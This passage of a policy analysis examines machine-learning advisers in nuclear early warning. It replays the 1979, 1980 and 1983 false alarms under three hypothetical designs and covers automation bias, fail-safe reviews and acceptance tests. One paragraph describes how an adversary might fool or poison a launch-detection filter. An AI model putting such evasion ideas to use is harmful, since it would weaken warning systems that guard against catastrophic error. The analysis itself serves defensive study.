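That second limit is hard to verify because the data contain no real attacks. The gap is smaller for a filter, because it classifies individual missiles and satellites have recorded many real launches. Hruby and Miller think developers would need to add simulated data mainly for newer or less tested missiles. Their argument is good for familiar missiles launched one at a time but weaker for hundreds of plumes at once. It also doesn't help the restraint adviser much, because the adviser must judge whether a whole alert looks like an attack.

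An enemy could also try to imitate whatever the filter discards, perhaps by using a dimmer engine or an unusual flight path. It could tamper with the data to hide a launch, which Hruby and Miller list as a risk. Or it could stage odd but harmless launches for years, so that developers would label them harmless and train the filter to ignore similar launches in a real attack. Defenders of the filter can reply that the attacker would be taking an enormous gamble, because test flights wouldn't reveal whether the American filter had discarded them and radar might still detect the missiles. This reply fails if the attacker has stolen the software and can test against a copy. It is much stronger if officers can still see the tracks that the filter has rejected.

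Leaders may follow software that confirms an attack but ignore software that questions one. Hruby and Miller describe both automation bias, the tendency to trust a program's advice too readily, and a "trust gap", in which people distrust that advice when it contradicts their experience or intuition. A president who already believes that missiles are coming could show either one, depending on the advice. The software would then add to the pressure to launch when it agreed with the alarm and have no effect when it disagreed.

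A machine learning adviser would probably do more good earlier in the process, with warning officers who can call a radar site to check its objection. The objection also needs a separate channel to the leadership. In Russia, according to Hruby and Miller, an automated warning goes to the leadership while the duty officer reports through a separate channel and can argue for blocking the warning. The adviser's objection could be sent the same way, although leaders would still receive it as a correction to an alarm they had already heard.

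### Raising doubt and raising the alarm

A machine check is safer if it can only cast doubt on an alarm, because it then can't start a false one, though it can still make a real attack look false. A program that can also raise the alarm can make both mistakes. Hruby and Miller report that in 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, favoured putting a human on the loop rather than in it for nuclear missile detection, to take advantage of the machine's speed. With that arrangement, a false alarm could go out unless someone stopped it in time.

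*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends using AI to enhance human oversight, which fits a program that may only raise doubt about an alarm. Current policy doesn't distinguish such a program from one that may do more. McGuire, for example, would keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons but have it "throughout our NC3 complex", which allows both kinds of program.

Even a program that is only allowed to flag alarms as doubtful can make people more confident in an alarm, because they will notice when it isn't flagged. Suppose a real attack and a false alarm are equally likely, and the program flags 90 per cent of false alarms and 5 per cent of real attacks. If it doesn't flag an alarm, the probability of a real attack rises from 50 per cent to about 90 per cent.

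- If it objects, the odds become 0.05 / 0.90, and the probability of an attack falls from 50 to about 5 per cent.
- If it doesn't object, the odds become 0.95 / 0.10, and the probability rises to about 90 per cent.

The better the adviser is at catching false alarms, the more strongly its silence suggests that an attack is real. This reasoning is sound for the kinds of false alarm it can recognise. But it might miss every false alarm of a kind it has never encountered, and leaders would then believe an attack was 90 per cent likely when the evidence still supported only about 50 per cent.

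A command could forbid crews to raise their confidence rating just because the adviser had flagged no problem, but it couldn't stop a president from becoming more confident for that reason. It would help more if the adviser listed the explanations it had tested and those it could not test. An officer who read "Reflected sunlight not tested, no data on cloud" would know that the adviser had not ruled out an error like the one in 1983.

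## Which Cold War checks survive under three designs

An adviser's list of what it could not test can direct officers to the missing evidence, but whether they can get it depends on how engineers have arranged the rest of the warning system. Three hypothetical designs can show how much that arrangement matters. No government has announced any of them for nuclear warning.

In the separate-verdicts design, each sensor's chain has its own learned software. One program classifies satellite detections and another classifies radar detections. Officers at every command post receive both classifications and combine them.

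In the open-streams design, learned fusion merges the data into one score. Officers at every post can also look at each sensor's data, including the satellite's infrared picture, and telephone each sensor site.

In the score-only design, officers at the command posts receive only the merged score. When the score passes a threshold, it also triggers alerts automatically, such as an order for bomber crews to start their engines. Officers can cancel an alert, and only the president can order a launch.

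Public documents don't show which design the Pentagon would prefer. In its call for the Synthesis Engine, which doesn't mention nuclear warning, DIU asks for both displays that people can read and machine-to-machine links that would drive automated command and control. DIU also requires a record of where the data came from, so a company couldn't supply a score alone, but it could supply that record and still connect the score to automatic alerts.

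### Three false alarms replayed

The three alarms are the simulated attack of November 1979, the failed chip of June 1980 and the sunlight of September 1983. The replay rests on these assumptions:

- The sensors work as they did then, and each fault occurs at the same point in the chain.
- The programs normally score harmless data low and attacks high, but their training included nothing like the fault in question.
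- In the open-streams design, the sensor data reach the posts without passing through the fusion program.
- Crews at the sensor sites can see their own screens in every design, but in the score-only design they have no line to the command posts.
- Officers look at everything they have. Automation bias would make most of the results worse.

| False alarm | Separate verdicts | Open streams | Score only |
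|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack, 1979 | Both sensor programs find nothing, which contradicts NORAD's display | A high score, which the sensor data contradict | A high score at every post and nothing to compare it with |
| Failed chip, 1980 | The sensor verdicts contradict NORAD's corrupted messages | The sensor data contradict the corrupted score | Different scores at different posts, and no way to tell which is right |
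| Sunlight, 1983 | The satellite program reports launches, and radar can't test the report yet | A high score, but no missiles in the infrared picture | A high score, at least until radar should have detected the missiles |

In 1979 the false data were messages, not heat or radar echoes. According to the U.S. Space Force, the planned test simulated a third world war with hundreds of artificial launch messages. In the separate-verdicts design, programs in the sensors' own chains would have examined the real data and found nothing. Officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon would have compared those verdicts with a NORAD display full of missiles, much as they did at the time. The direct lines would have exposed the error, and the learned software would have added little.

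With open streams, the fusion program would probably have given the simulated attack a very high score. If it had also received the live sensor data, it would have had hundreds of launch messages alongside two sensors showing no launches. Its training would not have covered that combination, so nobody could have predicted its score. Officers could still have caught the error without understanding the score, by looking at the sensor data and calling a radar site.

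In the score-only design, every post would have shown the same high score, and bomber crews would have started their engines before anyone had judged whether the alarm was real. The engineers running the test and radar crews who received an alert while their own screens were blank might have suspected the cause, but neither group would have had a direct way to warn the officers. The officers' first evidence that there was no attack might have been the absence of explosions.

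The 1980 fault occurred after the analysis. A fusion program at NORAD would have received correct data and reported almost no chance of an attack, but the faulty chip would then have corrupted the report on its way to the other posts, however good the program was.

The form of the message would have affected how easily officers noticed the fault. In 1980 the chip replaced zeros with 2s in a count of missiles, which produced absurd numbers. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* describes one display, probably the Pentagon's, that showed 220 missiles as having already landed, which anyone could tell was false. If the message had carried a two-digit percentage instead, the same chip could have turned 00 into 02, 20 or 22. These are all believable scores, so an officer who saw 22 per cent would have had no reason to suspect a broken chip.

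Officers with only a score could still have telephoned each other and learned that their scores differed and something was broken, but they could not have checked either score against the sensors. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* raises a similar worry about replacing the 1980 display with an AI-generated assessment. A call to NORAD might not settle the matter if NORAD's own staff didn't know how the software had produced the assessment.

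Automatic alerts could also have triggered a real alert on 28 May 1980, when officers ignored a six-second false reading. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its equipment transmitted false information two or three times a year, and these events did not lead to conferences. An automatic trigger could have acted on each one. Requiring a reading to last ten seconds before it triggered an alert would have prevented the alert on 28 May but not the one on 3 June.

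The 1983 case shows a weakness in separate verdicts. The satellite program would have reported launches. The radar program would have reported nothing, but this could not have ruled out an attack at first, because real missiles would not have come into view for about 15 minutes. An officer who received only these two results would not have seen the picture in which Petrov's operators found no missiles. The open-streams design keeps that picture, but it helps only if someone at the post can read it.

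A score alone would also have left out the count of five missiles, Petrov's main reason for doubt. A well-designed program would have lowered its score once radar should have detected the missiles and had not. By then half their flight time would have passed, and the automatic alerts would have gone out long before.

### Feature by feature

The replays involve eight features of the Cold War system. In the table, "by default" means that a feature remains if engineers build the design as described, and "only by design" means that someone has to add a requirement or rule to keep it.

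| Feature | Separate verdicts | Open streams | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors that use different physics | By default | By default | Only by design |
| Separate processing | By default | Only by design | Not at all |
| Access to the source | Only by design | By default | Not at all |
| Posts with different duties | By default | By default | Not at all for the first alert |
| Knowledge of the political situation | By default | By default | By default, but with little to apply it to |
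| Time to check | By default | Only by design | Not at all before the first alert |
| Authority to disbelieve | Only by design | Only by design | Only by design |
| A reversible first step | By default | By default | Only by design |

The score-only design can still use both satellites and radars, which detect missiles through different physics. Their independence protects against a false alarm only if engineers make the program require evidence from both, and officers would have to trust that the engineers had done so.

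**Separate processing.** Software must turn raw sensor data into a picture. If the fusion program does this in the open-streams design, an error in it could affect both the score and the picture officers use to check that score. With such a system in 1979, the simulated missiles might also have appeared in the supposedly separate sensor streams.

According to Hayes, the American network already sends warning messages by both a fast route and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. The receiving centre deletes the second copy so that it does not process the same event twice. If the centre compared the copies before deleting one, it could detect a fault like the 1980 chip failure, provided the fault affected only one route.

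STRATCOM's 2011 instruction describes a procedure called "voice tell", in which sensor crews pass their data by voice in a set format when the data lines or the Cheyenne Mountain computers are out of action. In 1979 the computers were running but showing a false attack, so a rule on access to the source would have to let officers ask for a voice report whenever they doubted the display.

In the score-only design, one program both judges whether an attack is under way and orders the first steps to protect the forces. Hart and Goldwater found no support for giving both jobs to one command. The 2011 instruction allows STRATCOM, which controls nuclear forces, to assess an attack, but only if the command responsible for the assessment can't.

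Officers know the political situation whatever software they use, but a score alone gives them no missile count or launch sites to compare with that situation.

The separate-verdicts design already includes a check, because officers still have to combine the answers themselves. With open streams, the score may arrive before anyone has looked at the sensor data, and commanders may act on it at once. They would need a rule that set aside time to compare the score with the data.

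**Authority to disbelieve.** On 3 June 1980, officers had the evidence they needed almost from the start, but no procedure let them act on it quickly. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reports that NORAD gave an all-clear 3 minutes after the first false reading, assessed the information as false after 15 minutes, and issued a formal "no" after 29. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes. Software can't supply the authority to disbelieve a warning, so a rule has to state who may declare the system untrustworthy and which actions must then stop.

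One design would automate a reversible first step. Two minutes after the first reading on 3 June, SAC ordered its crews to start their engines, so an automatic trigger could have saved at most two minutes. Engineers would have to restrict the trigger to steps as easy to reverse as starting engines.

Even a restricted trigger could alarm a rival. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop feared states might assume the worst about each other's systems and believe that early warning could launch weapons automatically. A rival might believe this more readily if it saw bombers start their engines within seconds of an alarm. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, suggests that nuclear-armed states identify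 the attributes of AI systems that they find destabilising. A direct link from a score to an alert would be an obvious attribute to consider.

### Fail-safe reviews

Analysts have proposed several ways to protect these features. One is a fail-safe review, in which independent experts periodically examine a state's nuclear weapons and related systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. A US law required the defense secretary to charter one, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe Meeting Summaries and Related Documents*. The review ended in 2024. Fail-safe reviews are easier than arms control because each state can carry one out without negotiating with anyone.

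The safeguards described in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* include coded locks on weapons, physical safety switches and a rule that no one person can launch or detonate a weapon. These can stop someone who lacks authority, but they would not stop a president who ordered a launch because of a false alarm, since the order would be valid. A review that focused on weapons could therefore miss the loss of every check in the table.

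In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for a new generation of fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state that take account of AI, including its influence on how leaders interpret warnings. She argues that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that reviewers can adequately test the technology.

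Williams is right to widen the reviews to warning, but developers could retrain a fusion program many times between periodic reviews. Retraining could make the score depend almost entirely on one sensor without changing any connection between the computers. Hayes reports that a STRATCOM office keeps "strict control" of the warning system's architecture and procedures, partly through boards that approve changes. If those boards treated each retraining as a change to the system, they could look for a lost check before the new version went into use.

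### No agreed way to judge proposals

Reviewers would also need criteria. In February 2025, the Federation of American Scientists held a workshop with 30 officials, academics and other specialists. They knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to expand AI in NC3, or for comparing those proposals with changes that don't involve AI. The workshop was unclassified, so classified criteria may exist.

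STRATCOM's 2011 instruction refers to ten measures of effectiveness for regional missile warning, but censors removed them from the released text. Hayes's examples of what they cover mostly concern time, such as how long crews take to obtain dual phenomenology and how much warning remains before impact. If those examples are typical, the score-only design could do very well on such measures even though officers had lost every means of contradicting it.

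Newer tests don't yet measure whether a warning crew can recognise a false alarm. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for example, evaluates the tendencies of language models in scenarios about escalation, proliferation and arms control.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a standard assessment, led by STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office, that would test software under realistic conditions with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Experts would also attack the system to see how the software and its operators responded. The proposal concentrates on AI-invented content, over-reliance on AI, and security. It should also require testers to check whether each sensor's readings can still conflict with the others', and whether officers would find out if they did.

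### Replaying past alarms as an acceptance test

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use past false alarms as an acceptance test for nuclear warning software, meaning a test the software must pass before it goes into use. Sankaran came closest by suggesting that they be used to train an algorithm and to develop benchmarks for checking new alerts. An alarm used to train a program can't also be used to test it, because the program may recognise that alarm without being able to recognise a new one.

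DIU's call would allow such a test. Companies must give the government documentation for evaluating their models and data. DIU also prefers companies that can validate software against "representative operational test cases," but it doesn't require this or specify that the cases should include false alarms.

In a useful test, engineers would feed the original inputs into the complete system and seat a crew at its displays. They would record whether the crew rejected the alarm, how long this took and which alerts went out in the meantime. For the simulated attack of 1979, a reasonable standard would be to reject the alarm within six minutes, as officers did then. The test would also have to include simulated attacks, like officers' drills.

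Passing would be weak evidence of safety. If a crew and its software rejected all of about a dozen well-documented alarms, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that the crew and software would accept fewer than 22 per cent of similar ones. This figure assumes that the old alarms are a random sample of future ones. Crews might also recognise the famous cases, so testers would have to change details such as the number of missiles and the launch site.

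A larger archive that included any surviving records from before June 1980 would contain many real launches but few faults like the failed chip. Physical signals led to about 1,500 to 2,000 missile display conferences a year in 1979 and 1980, but nobody recorded false messages from faulty equipment before June 1980. More data wouldn't guarantee success either. Scharre told Breaking Defense (2025) that self-driving cars still make occasional fatal mistakes, even though they have abundant real-world data to learn from.

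Like training with archived signals, the test would have to run on separate equipment, and engineers would have to make sure that no message could pass from that equipment to the warning network. The simulation of November 1979 was supposed to run on an off-line backup system, but its data reached the warning network anyway.

### The cost in warning time

The main objection to keeping every check is that the checks use up warning time. Sankaran gives missile flight times of 8 to 35 minutes. A one-minute check uses about 3 per cent of the longest flight time and 12.5 per cent of the shortest.

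Most of the checks in the table take much less time than this suggests. A direct line to a sensor takes no time until someone uses it, and in 1979 officers needed only about a minute to do so. Bomber crews can start their engines without waiting for the result.

Combining the data streams into a fused score doesn't avoid the many minutes of waiting for radar. If the missiles haven't come into the radar's view, a score calculated four minutes after launch contains no useful radar evidence, and hiding the separate streams would keep officers from noticing that it's missing.

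The objection is strongest for missiles from submarines close to shore, which could land before a conference had finished. A government that insisted on launching before impact would then have to skip some checks and accept a greater risk of launching on a false alarm.

The Jamestown Foundation's analysts think China is making a similar choice. They judge that its launch-on-warning plans probably lack dual phenomenology, and that China would rather reduce false alarms through technology than adopt political or regulatory safeguards that might slow its response. An open-streams design alone would not make up for the lack of dual phenomenology, because officers can't compare a satellite's report with radar data they don't have.

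Faster software may not give leaders more time to decide. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that states may rush to automate their responses, which would shorten the time for decisions. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop raised the same danger and noted that governments can gain decision time in other ways, some less risky than adding AI. One way is to change nuclear doctrine so that a government does not depend on launching before impact and can wait for radar confirmation.
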